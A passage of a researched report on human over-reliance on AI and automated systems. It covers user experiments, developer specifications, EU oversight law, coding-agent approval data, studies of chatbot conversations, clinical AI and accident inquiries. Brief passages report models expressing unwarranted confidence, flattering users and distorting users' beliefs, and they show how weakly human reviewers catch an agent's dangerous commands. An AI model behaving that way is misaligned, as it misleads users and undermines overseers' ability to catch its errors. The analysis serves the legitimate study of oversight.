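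Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite effect when they tested answering first by itself. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university support office and predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Half made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's immediately. In each half, some also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction. The AI was wrong about four of the students.

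In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction agreed with its wrong predictions significantly more often than the others did. Their estimated odds of doing so were about 1.6 times as high, so if the others agreed with half of the wrong predictions, those who answered first would agree with about 61%. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's. Explanations made no clear difference to over-reliance.

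That explanation is hard to check because the researchers couldn't tell which of the participants who saw the AI's prediction immediately would have made the same mistake alone. When participants who answered first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 35% of the time.

The difference in tasks may also help explain why the two studies disagree. Someone who guesses at random matches a wrong yes-or-no prediction half the time, but matches a wrong choice from a list of ten only about a tenth of the time. Agreement with a wrong suggestion was therefore much better evidence of the AI's influence in the meal task, where each list had about ten options. The main comparison in *To Trust or to Think* also combined three forcing designs, so it doesn't show how much answering first contributed.

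Other results favour answering before seeing the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which answering first improved performance, and a 2022 experiment in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. The evidence doesn't show that the procedure reliably prevents over-reliance, so an employer considering it should test it on the actual task, including cases the system gets wrong.

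A trust questionnaire wouldn't be an adequate test. In the student experiment, people's reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often they agreed with the AI, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Among people who saw explanations, those who answered first reported more trust than those who didn't (3.34 against 3.09 out of 5). Without explanations, answering first made little difference (3.20 against 3.25).

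### Adapting the assistant to the user's trust

These remedies are the same for every user, although some users trust the system too much and others too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an assistant that responds to the user's current level of trust. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictitious patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then answered again. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

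Trust strongly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 across the three settings that the researchers tested. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

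These correlations are much higher than the 0.25 in the student experiment, but Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them from the average switch rate at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people and cases. They also asked about trust just before the next problem instead of once at the end. Both results can be true if trust affects people's behaviour on average but poorly predicts what any one person will do.

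The assistant added reasons for its answer when a participant's trust fell below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. The researchers tested the two interventions separately, each against an assistant that never changed its behavior. The ranges in the table cover the three settings and include only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI and trust was low or high.

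| | Reasons for the answer, when trust was low | Reasons against the answer, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Error the measure targets | rejecting right advice | accepting wrong advice |
| Reduction in that error | 13–31% | 10–23% |
| Reduction in the two error rates added together | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Improvement in final accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

The timing of explanations and final answers seems to matter. Explanations were less useful when participants saw them on every problem, and always showing doctors supporting explanations made them less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations see more misleading ones and stop believing them. A ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Participants who received supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the wait may explain part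 of their improvement.

Adapting to trust also worked with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in a test with 30 people per group. When trust was low, people rejected 44.4% of correct advice, down from 65.1%. When trust was high, they accepted 42.4% of wrong advice, down from 56.4%. Final accuracy in these cases rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

This would be harder to do at work, where few people will rate their trust after every decision. The researchers tried to predict the ratings from previous answers and outcomes, but their best method reached a correlation of only 0.51 and no method reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI was right, which kept their trust tied to its performance.

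High trust may also be justified. In the experiments with simulated assistants, the AI was right 64% to 71% of the time. Working alone, members of the public were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%. Encouraging doubt was fairly safe because people gained little by always following the AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time, encouraging doubt could lead people to reject good advice. A company could misuse the method by having its assistant argue harder whenever a customer had doubts. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against such manipulation and recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

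### Hedged wording and what developers promise

Most chatbot users see words instead of confidence scores. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
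| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, as they would be if 25 people had judged each phrase, so the smaller differences may be chance. The larger differences show how much a developer can change reliance through wording alone. People almost never relied on an answer that began with "maybe", but they relied on one that began with "I would answer" about two-thirds of the time, even though that phrase doesn't indicate how likely the answer is to be right.

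Hedging is useful only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. If a model adds "I'm not sure" to everything, people will also reject its right answers. The wording of the hedge also matters. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." did.

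Anthropic and OpenAI have both published aims for how their models should handle uncertainty. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it, but asks Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in the person's interest.

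In the late-2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty would or should affect what the user does. It ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer. It also asks its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on them. These problems are separate from a user adopting a wrong diagnosis or forecast, and a model could avoid one kind and still cause the other.

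These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave and are not evidence that the models behave that way. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises several studies in which models fell short of similar standards. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models favoured helpful, decisive answers over expressions of uncertainty. Harsha and colleagues (2023) found that models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when an explanation may matter most.

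Most of these models are older than the current ones, so the findings don't show how well Claude or OpenAI's models now meet their developers' aims. Jones and colleagues found less flattery in GPT-5 than in GPT-4.5, which suggests some improvement on related behaviour. But people still followed GPT-5 most of the time, so a change in the assistant's manner is not enough to show that users rely on it appropriately. To test that, researchers would have to measure whether the model's expressed doubts match its errors, and then whether users reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones.

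### Human review as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that employers use in recruitment or lenders use to assess credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

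Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two checks protect less than they appear to if both people start from the AI's proposed match and make the same mistake.

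These duties do not apply yet, so nobody can measure what compliance with the article achieves. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July delayed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

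The experiments cast doubt on whether awareness of automation bias helps much by itself. When Li and colleagues warned people about an overconfident AI, most recognised the problem but did not become clearly more accurate. Besides awareness, Article 14 covers the system's design and the overseer's power to intervene, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation could therefore have trained staff and a working stop button without knowing whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

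Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment with Chen, raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviews 41 policies and argues that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies require. He concludes that the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

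Suppose an agency's staff wrongly reject 200 out of 10,000 benefit claims. A new system would wrongly reject 500, but the agency adopts it because officials will review every rejection. If they catch 40% of the errors, 300 people will still wrongly lose their benefits, 100 more than before. The review prevents 200 of the system's errors, but the agency would not have adopted the system without it.

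Green's argument is weaker when a system makes fewer errors than the people it replaces, or when reviewers have information the system lacks. In those cases, even imperfect review can be worth having. The argument also depends on how well people do at a particular task, and the results on forced thinking and adaptive assistance suggest that better design can help them catch more errors. But these results support a review procedure only where somebody has tested it, and Green objects to policies that assume the procedure will work.

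Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. Agencies would then submit both claims to public review. An agency could gather some of this evidence in a trial by planting known errors among ordinary cases and counting how many its reviewers catch, as long as it corrects any they miss before anyone acts on them.

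## Records of systems in use and surveys of users

Records of real work show how people treat a system over months, although they contain no planted errors and often nobody knows which of the system's answers were wrong.

### Automatic approval in a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the programming agent that the data analysts used. At the time, the agent asked permission by default before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could switch to full automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it was working.

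People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions chose it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

The rise in automatic approval fits a feedback loop between good results and reduced checking. On its own, it suggests that users gradually give up control, but Anthropic argues that they change how they supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic calls "active monitoring".

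This is plausible, but an interruption rate is an incomplete measure of oversight, because users can also stop an action by refusing it when the agent asks for permission. Suppose that in every 100 turns, new users refuse an action in 8 and interrupt the agent in another 5, while experienced users on automatic approval never see a request and interrupt in 9. The experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often, but they step in less often overall, in 9 turns rather than 13.

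Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

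The figures may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Others may have disliked the default and taken a while to change it.

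To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know when the agent made mistakes. If experienced users are monitoring the agent, they should interrupt mostly when it is going wrong, and early enough to prevent damage. The share of mistakes left in the finished work should then be no higher than when they approved every step. If they have given up control, more mistakes should get through as they gain experience, even on tasks of the same difficulty. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time and count refusals as well as interruptions. Software development would suit such a study because tests and later repairs reveal many of the mistakes.

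Anthropic found that its agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If employees stepped in less because the agent had improved, they had good reason to rely on it more. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees probably know the agent's weaknesses better than most customers do.

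Users also lose less by giving up step-by-step approval if they were catching few problems that way. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these commands are presumably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

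Parasuraman and Manzey's account of learned carelessness predicts this decline, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful to begin with. They also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. Still, a reviewer who misses six out of seven dangerous commands has little control.

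Users are less ready to approve a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents. They may be saving their judgment for the decisions that matter most to them, but dangerous commands can also appear outside plans. These figures don't show whether people who stop approving individual steps start watching the agent instead.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions have started with automatic approval unless the user chooses otherwise. The number of sessions with automatic approval will therefore be an even weaker measure of users' trust in the agent than before.

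### Conversations about personal decisions

Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave their partner cannot test the answer the way a programmer can test code by running it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment potential. The assistant may distort a user's beliefs about reality, the user may hand it moral judgments, or the user may hand it decisions and actions that depend on their own values.

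Sharma and colleagues define people as disempowered to the extent that they end up with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. Handing over judgments or decisions is a kind of deference, but it isn't always harmful under this definition. For example, someone who lets the assistant plan a week of meals and is happy with the result isn't disempowered. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm.

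To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. The models then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. The average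 over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for people who bring the assistant a personal problem.

In one common pattern, a user asks what to say to a partner or a date, sends the assistant's words unchanged, and comes back for the next message. According to the summaries, some later regretted it, feeling that the message "wasn't me" and that they should have trusted their own intuition. In 0.018% of conversations, which would be about 270 in the sample, the classifier found signs that users had done something they regretted or that otherwise conflicted with their values. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant.

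These rates are only as accurate as the model's ratings. When the researchers compared a set of those ratings with human ratings, over 95% were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. For example, if people rate a conversation as mild and the model rates it as moderate, the two count as agreeing, but only the model's rating would add the conversation to the 8%.

Small error rates also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about 750 of the 1,140. The screening model also wrongly dropped slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. When the researchers looked for people who treated the assistant as an authority, the classifier also picked out people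 who made the assistant call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues say their figures give a broad picture and shouldn't be taken as precise estimates.

The problem may be growing. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People discussed the riskiest topics more often, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although the increase was spread over several months.

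The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 900 users complain about basic mistakes in one month and 100 rate conversations about their relationships. If a better model halves the complaints, relationship conversations rise from 10% to 18% of the ratings, even though nobody uses the assistant differently. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were lower than average when the transcript showed that the user had acted against their values, probably because many of these users were expressing regret. But ratings were higher than average when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. A person convinced of something false has no reason to complain, so users' satisfaction at the time is a bad guide to whether they should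 have deferred.

The main gap in the transcripts is that they don't show what the user would have written without help or how the relationship turned out. A shy person whose use of the AI's wording led to a happy marriage may have left the same transcript as someone who privately came to regret it.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty risk score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided the kind of comparison these transcripts lack. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

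The fault fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros instead of the real figures, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown. They compared these scores with what workers did in 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced.

| Reports | Share investigated |
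|---|---|
| Before the tool, would have qualified for the mandatory mark | 58% |
| With the tool, should have had the mark | 71% |
| With the tool, had the mark | 66% |
| With the tool, had the mark by mistake | 57% |
| Score shown as 11–15, but too low | almost 60% |
| Score shown as 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but afterward they chose more of the high-risk ones. They didn't follow it blindly. Among families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated those whose risk it had underestimated about twice as often as the others. If they had relied on the score alone, they would have investigated families with the same score equally often.

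Later outcomes suggest that the workers chose well. Among the families in that range whom a social worker visited, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families whose reports the workers had closed, so the data can't show how many children at risk the workers missed.

Workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. In the highest band, they investigated families with overestimated scores noticeably less often than families with correct scores, but not in the lower bands. They also investigated 57% of the reports mistakenly marked as mandatory. Some of those may have warranted investigation for other reasons, since the score was never meant to be the only basis for the decision. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from closing the rest.

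The workers could correct for a wrong score without realising it was wrong. They heard the call and could open the family's records, which still contained the right information. A worker who read the file and made up their own mind would have treated a family whose risk was underestimated as high-risk without giving the score much thought. The workers' judgment was therefore partly independent of the score's errors, as in the 70/90 model.

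Still, these errors were fairly easy to catch because they were in the inputs, which workers could look up. Workers might have done worse if the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from correct inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measure the workers against the recalculated score, which is another prediction and not the truth about a family. Some recalculated inputs differed only because the facts of a case had changed since the call, for example when investigators identified a different person as the perpetrator.

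De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to do the job before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired afterwards would read the records as carefully. Experienced staff might also lose the habit after using a good system for long enough.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such a loss among experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Their 2025 study covers more than 1,400 colonoscopies done without AI, some from before the doctors began using it routinely and some from several months after. AI systems for colonoscopy mark possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) notes that many trials had already found doctors detect more adenomas with this help.

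According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they had worked with AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after doctors had worked with AI.

Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspects that over-reliance is part of the reason. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, or they may have been just as skilled but less attentive because they had got used to a system that points things out. The detection rate after several months does not distinguish between these explanations. An employer would want to know which is right, because attention might return after a few unassisted examinations, while lost skill would require retraining.

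The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. The two periods involved different patients, and adjusting for age and sex doesn't remove every difference between them. A heavier workload could also have lowered detection. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need detection rates over the same months from clinics that didn't adopt AI. Scimex reports that the researchers acknowledge the limits of an observational study and call for more research.

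The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Doctors might learn from a system that keeps showing them growths they would have missed, but they might also look less carefully because they expect the system to find them. The balance could differ between clinics, depending on how often doctors still work without the system and whether they look for themselves before it marks anything.

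Even if the fall in Poland was real and AI caused it, the clinics shouldn't necessarily stop using AI. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives, then in 34% with its help and 22% without it. If they use AI for nine patients in ten, they now find adenomas in about 33% of patients overall, so patients are better off on average. Patients would be worse off on average only if doctors worked without the system more than half the time. But those who come when the system is down would be worse off than before AI arrived, because doctors would find adenomas in only 22% of them.

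### A mammography trial with measured outcomes

In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, doctors delegated part of the work to an AI system, and researchers then checked what happened to the patients. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

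The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two rounds of screening or within two years of the last one. A radiologist who wrongly accepted the system's judgment that a mammogram looked normal would raise this rate.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
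| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper end of the interval falls just below that. The trial therefore shows that delegation didn't make interval cancers much more common. It doesn't show that AI made them less common. (The headline of AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* is wrong, although the article itself describes the numbers as comparable.)

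The higher share of cancers found with AI is hard to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared afterwards. Screening with AI thus found roughly 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would not have come to light during the study without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

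AuntMinnie reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. With no sign of more missed cancers or false alarms, that is a strong argument for the arrangement. It is much stronger than the system's accuracy alone would have been, because the trial tested the whole procedure, including any tendency of radiologists to accept wrong suggestions. If radiologists in Sweden followed wrong suggestions, as those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did, they did so rarely enough that patients as a group did no worse.

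The trial doesn't show how far an individual radiologist should defer to the system. It supports using the system to decide which mammograms need a second reader, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test leaving radiologists out. It also measured radiologists' work only while they had the system, so it doesn't show whether they would now do worse without it, as the doctors in Poland seemed to. A programme could find out by regularly giving its radiologists some mammograms to read unaided.

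### What users say about their own reliance

Researchers use records to see what people did and surveys to find out what they were thinking. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) asked 610 people how willing they would be to let AI replace or overrule human judgment. They coined "algority" for the tendency to give an algorithm the kind of authority people would otherwise give a human expert.

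Participants answered questions about everyday and serious choices, such as whether they would follow a navigation system or a friend who suggested another route, and whether they would rather have an AI or a human decide the outcome of a criminal case, a loan application or a job interview. They also rated their general trust in automation.

People who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to defer. The strongest correlation with trust, 0.26, was for willingness to let AI replace experts, so trust accounts for about 7% of the differences between people on that question. The correlations for criminal judgment (0.18) and navigation (0.16) are too close together to support the claim in the paper's abstract that the link holds particularly in high-stakes situations.

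The sample also limits how well the survey's results apply to the public. The survey went first to computer science students at one university in Milan, and participants then passed it on to others. Over 60% of the participants were under 26. They answered between November 2022 and January 2024, when most people had little experience of chatbots, and answers could well be different today.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who work with information and collected 936 real examples of how these people had used AI in their jobs. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), the main finding was that workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more, such as verifying and refining its answers.

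The survey would have produced the same result whether confidence in AI makes people think less or, as the feedback loop predicts, checking less makes them more confident.

The task could also explain the answers about both confidence and thinking. A worker who asks AI to alphabetize a list can be confident in the result and has little to think about, while the same worker using it to draft a contract has reason to be less confident and to think harder. Across those two tasks, higher confidence would go with less thinking even if confidence had no effect on thinking.

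The survey also included only people who used AI at least once a week, so it missed those who had tried it and given up. Leaving them out can distort the relationship between trust and checking. Suppose that 200 of 400 workers trust AI and 200 don't, and that half of each group check its answers. The 100 who neither trust AI nor check it then stop using it, because they can't get anything useful from it. Among the 300 who remain, only half of those who trust AI check its answers, but all of those who distrust it do. In a survey of these users, trust would appear to halve checking, even though it has no effect.

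Both surveys also rely on people's descriptions of themselves. Milella and Cabitza's participants predicted what they would do in situations that many had never faced, and experiments have found only a weak link between stated trust and behaviour. Lee and colleagues asked about past tasks, but people may not notice or correctly remember how much effort they put into a task. A person who read an answer quickly and found nothing wrong may sincerely report having checked it. People who think of themselves as careful may also overstate their critical thinking and report more confidence in their own abilities.

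Even if workers accurately reported thinking less, that wouldn't show over-reliance. Neither survey tested whether the AI's answers were right, so the results can't distinguish a worker who reasonably trusted a good answer from one who let a mistake through.

Combining a survey with a record of behaviour would remove some of these problems. An employer could ask workers how confident they were in an answer and log whether they opened its sources before using it. To test whether confidence reduces checking, researchers would have to change the workers' confidence, for example by telling a randomly chosen half of them how often the AI had been right on similar tasks. If confidence does reduce checking, a good record should lead that half to open fewer sources. The researchers would then need to check the answers themselves to count the mistakes the workers missed as a result.

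## Accidents and wrongful decisions traced to trust in a system

Accident investigators start with an answer they know was wrong, unlike most researchers who use surveys or usage records. They then examine equipment and logs and question witnesses to find out why people acted on that answer.

### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The next night, with 1,509 people on board, it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

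The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (NTSB, 1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna had separated enough for the receiver to lose its satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship steadily off course. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates, and the radar map kept showing the ship on its planned route.

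The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and displaying "SOL" and "DR" in small characters, but it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The installer could have connected a loud external alarm to the receiver but did not do so.

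The officers had some reason to expect a GPS fault to be obvious, because earlier faults had usually set off a loud alarm on the autopilot and made the radar map jump. The alarm sounded when the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the one the autopilot worked out by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. STN Atlas said that nobody had told it the receiver would switch to dead reckoning.

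The crew's manual check had the same weakness, because the officers took the coordinates for the hourly chart plots their master required from the GPS receiver. The ship also had a working receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system independent of GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positions at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was already about 14 miles off course at 5 p.m., so a real comparison was very unlikely to have given that result. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

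Other signs appeared that evening.

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | A radar target appeared where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | He took it for that buoy without seeing it. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away from the expected one |
| About 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights that ships in the lanes can't normally see | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
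| By 9:45 p.m. | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| Soon after 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer took no action |
| 10:25 p.m. | The ship ran aground | |

The second officer explained that he had reported the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had missed it. He trusted the display even though the missing buoy should have made him doubt it. His false report also denied the master a chance to discover the error. Either man could have overruled the autopilot at any time. Minutes before the grounding, the ship suddenly swerved, and the master set a second radar to a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. A depth alarm could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

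The officers made an omission error when they missed the small warning on the receiver and a commission error when they accepted the wrong buoy. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed their over-reliance and the second officer's failure to act, but also the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment and procedures. The second officer had learned the system on the job in three weeks, without an exam, and no international rule required more.

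The NTSB suggests that three and a half years of reliable service may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. That can't fully explain the second officer's behaviour, because he had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier. He may have learned from his colleagues how far to trust the system. The NTSB also thinks the officers had come to depend on the loud alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of checking the receiver's status display.

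### Patriot missile batteries

The Royal Majesty's officers had more than a day to find their mistake, but in March 2003, early in the Iraq war, the crew of a US Army Patriot missile-defence battery in Kuwait had about one minute. The battery's radar picked up a British Tornado jet descending towards the jet's base. The system displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

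The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew contacted headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and didn't have a wider picture of the airspace.

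The crew had formal authority to hold their fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the warning had been right, waiting could have killed them. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They followed that training and the rules of engagement, so it would be misleading to describe the decision to fire as a personal failure of judgment.

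According to the Ministry of Defence, the absence of a reply was one of the characteristics that Patriot used to classify a target as a missile. The missing reply may have looked like confirmation that the target was hostile, but anyone who treated it as evidence separate from the warning was counting it twice.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the whole war. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* identifies the aircraft as one British and one American fighter. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

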